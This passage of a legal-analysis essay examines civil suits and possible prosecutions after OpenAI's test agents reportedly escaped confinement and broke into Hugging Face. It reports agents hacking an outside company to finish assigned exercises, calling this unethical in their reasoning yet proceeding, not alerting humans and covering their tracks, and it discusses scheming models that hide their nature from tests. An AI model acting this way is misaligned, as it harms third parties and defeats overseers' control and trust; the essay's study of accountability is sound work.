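Other developers then found similar incidents. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations during testing and one of Meta's had hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure. The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says most of the cases it has identified were low severity.

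### A nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for what its rogue AI did.

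LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. That law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST owned none of the computers, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the break-in. California's highest court accepted a similar kind of injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and isn't asking for damages.

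LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. The statute doesn't fit this case neatly, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff. The agents harmed Hugging Face, whereas LASST lost staff time because it decided to respond. OpenAI could argue, without blaming the AI, that this free, deliberate and informed decision broke the chain of responsibility. A court that accepts diverted time as an injury would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat every claim of this kind.

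The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle. AB 316 removes one of OpenAI's possible defences, but LASST still has to prove every part of its case. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

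The allegation about the agents helps only if what an AI registers counts as its developer's knowledge. Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees know, but an AI is not legally an employee or an agent. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. This presumption might fill the gap, but no court has to adopt it.

The dates weaken the allegation about the staff. By 5 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of the company's own systems, but that isn't the same as knowing that the agents would break into someone else's. If a Californian court followed the federal standard in *Global-Tech*, LASST would have to show that staff thought a break-in highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. The staff investigated, shut down the system and repaired it. Restarting the tests two days later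 may well have been rash, but it doesn't look like an effort to stay ignorant. Internal messages may show something worse.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It also says that it has taken a series of actions in response to the break-in.

### The state's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a separate suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable danger or obstruction affecting the community) and broke the Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is also asking for civil penalties.

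The state's case depends less on what anyone at OpenAI knew about Hugging Face than LASST's does. The nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger to everyone with a computer on the internet, so the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted this particular break-in. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. If it did, that wrong involved no intervening act, because OpenAI made the statements itself.

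California Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. So far this is an allegation, and the published dates neither prove nor disprove it. Two days is a short time to repair a system that agents had just taken over, so the work may have been hurried, but the dates don't show why.

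OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This is a weak defence, because in *The T.J. Hooper* the tug owner was liable even though most tugs lacked radios too. The reply may help the state, since a problem the whole industry had identified is hard to call unforeseeable. But that depends on when the industry identified it, and most of the public disclosures came after July.

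Four other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together a few days earlier, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, was one of their lawyers. The nonprofits allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". Such knowledge would be useful evidence of foresight, but the allegation is very general, and a court would still have to decide what a careful company should do, short of not building AI at all.

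As far as news reports showed, OpenAI had not answered Bonta's complaint in court when Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) appeared on 17 November. By early December there were no reports of a ruling or a motion to dismiss in his case or in the one LASST filed in September.

### Why a prosecution would be difficult

AB 316 applies only to civil claims, so in a criminal trial OpenAI could still try to argue that its models broke the chain of responsibility, though it probably wouldn't need to.

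The obvious American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which repeatedly requires that the defendant acted "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies were trying to hack anyone. He also thought that even if an AI agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

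The break-in has no known guilty principal whose criminal intention the models could have carried out. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted a break-in at Hugging Face.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seems to take a similar view. He told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau can't punish someone who lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. But OpenAI was running its models itself, and his second remark doesn't cover a company that builds a model lawfully and then tests it carelessly.

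Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. Recklessness would be easier to prove. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's provision on recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access to the computer, so prosecutors relying on it would face Raj's objection again.

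British law has the same difficulty. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have had. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do this kind of harm.

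Mishcon de Reya also suggests that the next company in this position will find it harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the consequences. That is surely right, but it matters more in a negligence case than in a prosecution. A developer can think a break-in is quite likely and still not intend one. English juries may infer intention if a defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, but few developers will ever be that sure of what their models will do.

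A legislature could fill the gap by making it a crime to test or release dangerous AI recklessly. This could work like the offence of dangerous driving, which is a crime even if the driver doesn't hit anyone. Prosecutors would then not need to trace responsibility through the AI's act, because the crime would be complete before the AI did anything.

### Whether the models' act was free

On Hart and Honoré's view, OpenAI would escape responsibility for the break-in if the models acted freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the relevant facts. The evidence of this knowledge is stronger than any the company in the invented example had. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST, citing METR's independent investigation, says some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". None of them tried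 to alert a human, and some reportedly tried to cover their tracks.

In court, remarks like these would be strong evidence against a human hacker. They suggest that at least some of the agents weren't treating Hugging Face as just another exercise. But about 700 agents took part, according to LASST, and a remark by one doesn't show what another had noticed. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced its behaviour. An agent that writes "unethical" and carries on may be ignoring a reason it recognises, as Matilda did, or may only have learned to use the word, and the published remarks are consistent with either.

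A different condition on Moore's list makes the company's defence much weaker here than in the bank theft. The later actor must have a motive that the defendant did not supply. The models broke into Hugging Face to do well in exercises that OpenAI had set. A defender might point out that a salesman who commits fraud to meet his employer's target still acts freely, even though the employer supplied a motive. But the salesman has reasons of his own, such as keeping his job or earning a bonus. Nothing published so far shows that the models had any purpose beyond the task.

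It is also doubtful that the models are responsible agents, for the same reasons as in the invented example. So the chain isn't broken, and OpenAI remains responsible even on the view most favorable to developers. If someone proved that the models were free and responsible, OpenAI would still have to deal with Hart and Honoré's exception for people whose job is to guard against the wrongdoer, because only OpenAI was in a position to contain the models.

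### Whether the models were OpenAI's instrument

The break-in fits the instrument view better than most cases because OpenAI made the choices at all five of Hilbert's layers. It trained the models, chose the exercises, turned off the safeguards and gave the instructions, and its staff should have been watching. There was no customer or outside user to share the blame.

In Scientific American, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, comes close to the instrument view. He denies that the system had "gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagrees in part. He thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and says that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

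Hobbhahn's objection is the one that matters for responsibility. Suppose a security company asks a trainee to practise picking locks in its workshop, and he breaks into the house next door because he thinks the answers are there. The company may have to pay for the damage, but it didn't want a burglary. Like the Davos sponsorship, the Hugging Face break-in was an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal.

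Both lawsuits sometimes write as if the AI agents were OpenAI's instruments. LASST writes that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and the Attorney General refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The Attorney General's phrase is better read as a claim about who must answer for the attack, because taken literally it would mean that OpenAI hacked Hugging Face on purpose.

Under the instrument view, OpenAI is therefore responsible, but that view doesn't establish how serious the wrong was. Employers' liability might be a more useful comparison, since OpenAI's models, unlike the drunken sailor in *Bushey*, were doing their assigned work. But the law doesn't yet extend that liability to what an AI does.

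In Tucker's article, Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the models to a tiger, though he wasn't sure the comparison fit. He says an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if the owner meant no harm. Because this makes responsibility depend on whether the cage was locked, it is closer to the scope-of-risk view than to the strict American rule for wild animals.

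### Whether the break-in was the risk OpenAI took

On the scope-of-risk view, the first step is to find what OpenAI did wrong, if anything. Testing models for hacking skills wasn't wrong in itself, because developers need to know what a model can do before they can decide how to guard against it. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, calls such testing "totally normal" in Scientific American and says people have done it for years.

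The decision to restart on 7 July is the most questionable. Agents had already reached the internet in May, and two days before the restart, staff had learned that agents in these tests could take over a system meant to confine them. A careful developer would have foreseen that the agents might also get into other people's computers.

The advice given on 27 June is harder to connect with the harm than the later restart, although it looks worse at first because staff let the run continue despite an alert. If they had stopped the run that day, they might have discovered the compromise a week sooner, made the same repairs and restarted anyway. But if they had kept the tests switched off after 5 July, the models under test could not have broken into Hugging Face the following week.

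If restarting was careless, that was because the models might get out and attack someone, which they did. *Dorset Yacht* is a close match. The young offenders' choices didn't protect the Home Office, because its officers were there to prevent such choices. It also wouldn't have helped the officers to say that the boys had never taken that particular yacht before.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer. It made repairs before restarting, and the models escaped through a different, previously unknown weakness. The company has described the break-in as "unprecedented", and no similar case was public at the time. Lord Reid thought the boys' behaviour had to be very likely, not just possible. OpenAI could say that an attack on an outside company seemed remote in early July.

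But the repairs dealt with the weaknesses staff had found, and the more worrying discovery was that the models could find new ones. A developer could take precautions against the next weakness without knowing what it was. Saxe thinks OpenAI should probably have physically isolated the test environment, though he admits he doesn't know the details of its setup. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks monitoring each agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not previously done so. Woodward calls letting the models get that far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

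All three spoke after the event, when it is easy to see which warning mattered. Even so, the dates make it hard to believe that OpenAI took all reasonable care, and this view gives the clearest reason for holding it responsible. A jury could still disagree under this view, for example if OpenAI showed that its engineers had good reason to think the repairs were enough.

Hugging Face might still have trouble getting compensation from a developer that was only careless. If its losses were mostly the cost of investigating the break-in and replacing credentials, a negligence claim would be subject to the same rule about purely financial losses as the bank customers' claim. California's computer-crime law does cover the cost of checking a hacked system, but only against someone who acted knowingly. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty of care is meant to fill this kind of gap, but a court would have to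 extend it from releasing a model to testing one.

### How the case differs from a scheming AI

The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do what OpenAI had asked, by means it would have forbidden. As far as anyone knows, they weren't pursuing a secret plan. Hobbhahn says that calling them "rogue" shouldn't suggest a model "developing malicious goals of its own". The models also covered their tracks, which was deceptive but seems to have served the same task.

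A scheming model would give its developer a better argument on two points. First, the model's motive might be one that nobody had supplied, which would make it easier to meet one of the conditions for a free act that the Hugging Face case fails. Second, the model might have passed its tests by hiding what it was like, so the developer could claim to have been deceived. OpenAI can't claim that about what happened in July, because it had removed the safeguards to see the models at their most dangerous, and by 5 July it had seen them take over one of its own systems.

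OpenAI was also testing the models rather than selling this use of them, so American product liability law may not apply. Hugging Face had not agreed to the tests or benefited from them, so its position is much like that of the bank's customers.

The purpose of the tests counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. A company that releases a model early to beat a rival is mostly serving itself, whereas everyone benefits if developers test models' hacking ability before release. If courts made developers pay for every accident during testing, some might test less. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses also does useful work, but people would still hold it responsible if its staff found a broken seal, mended it, and went back to work without checking the others.
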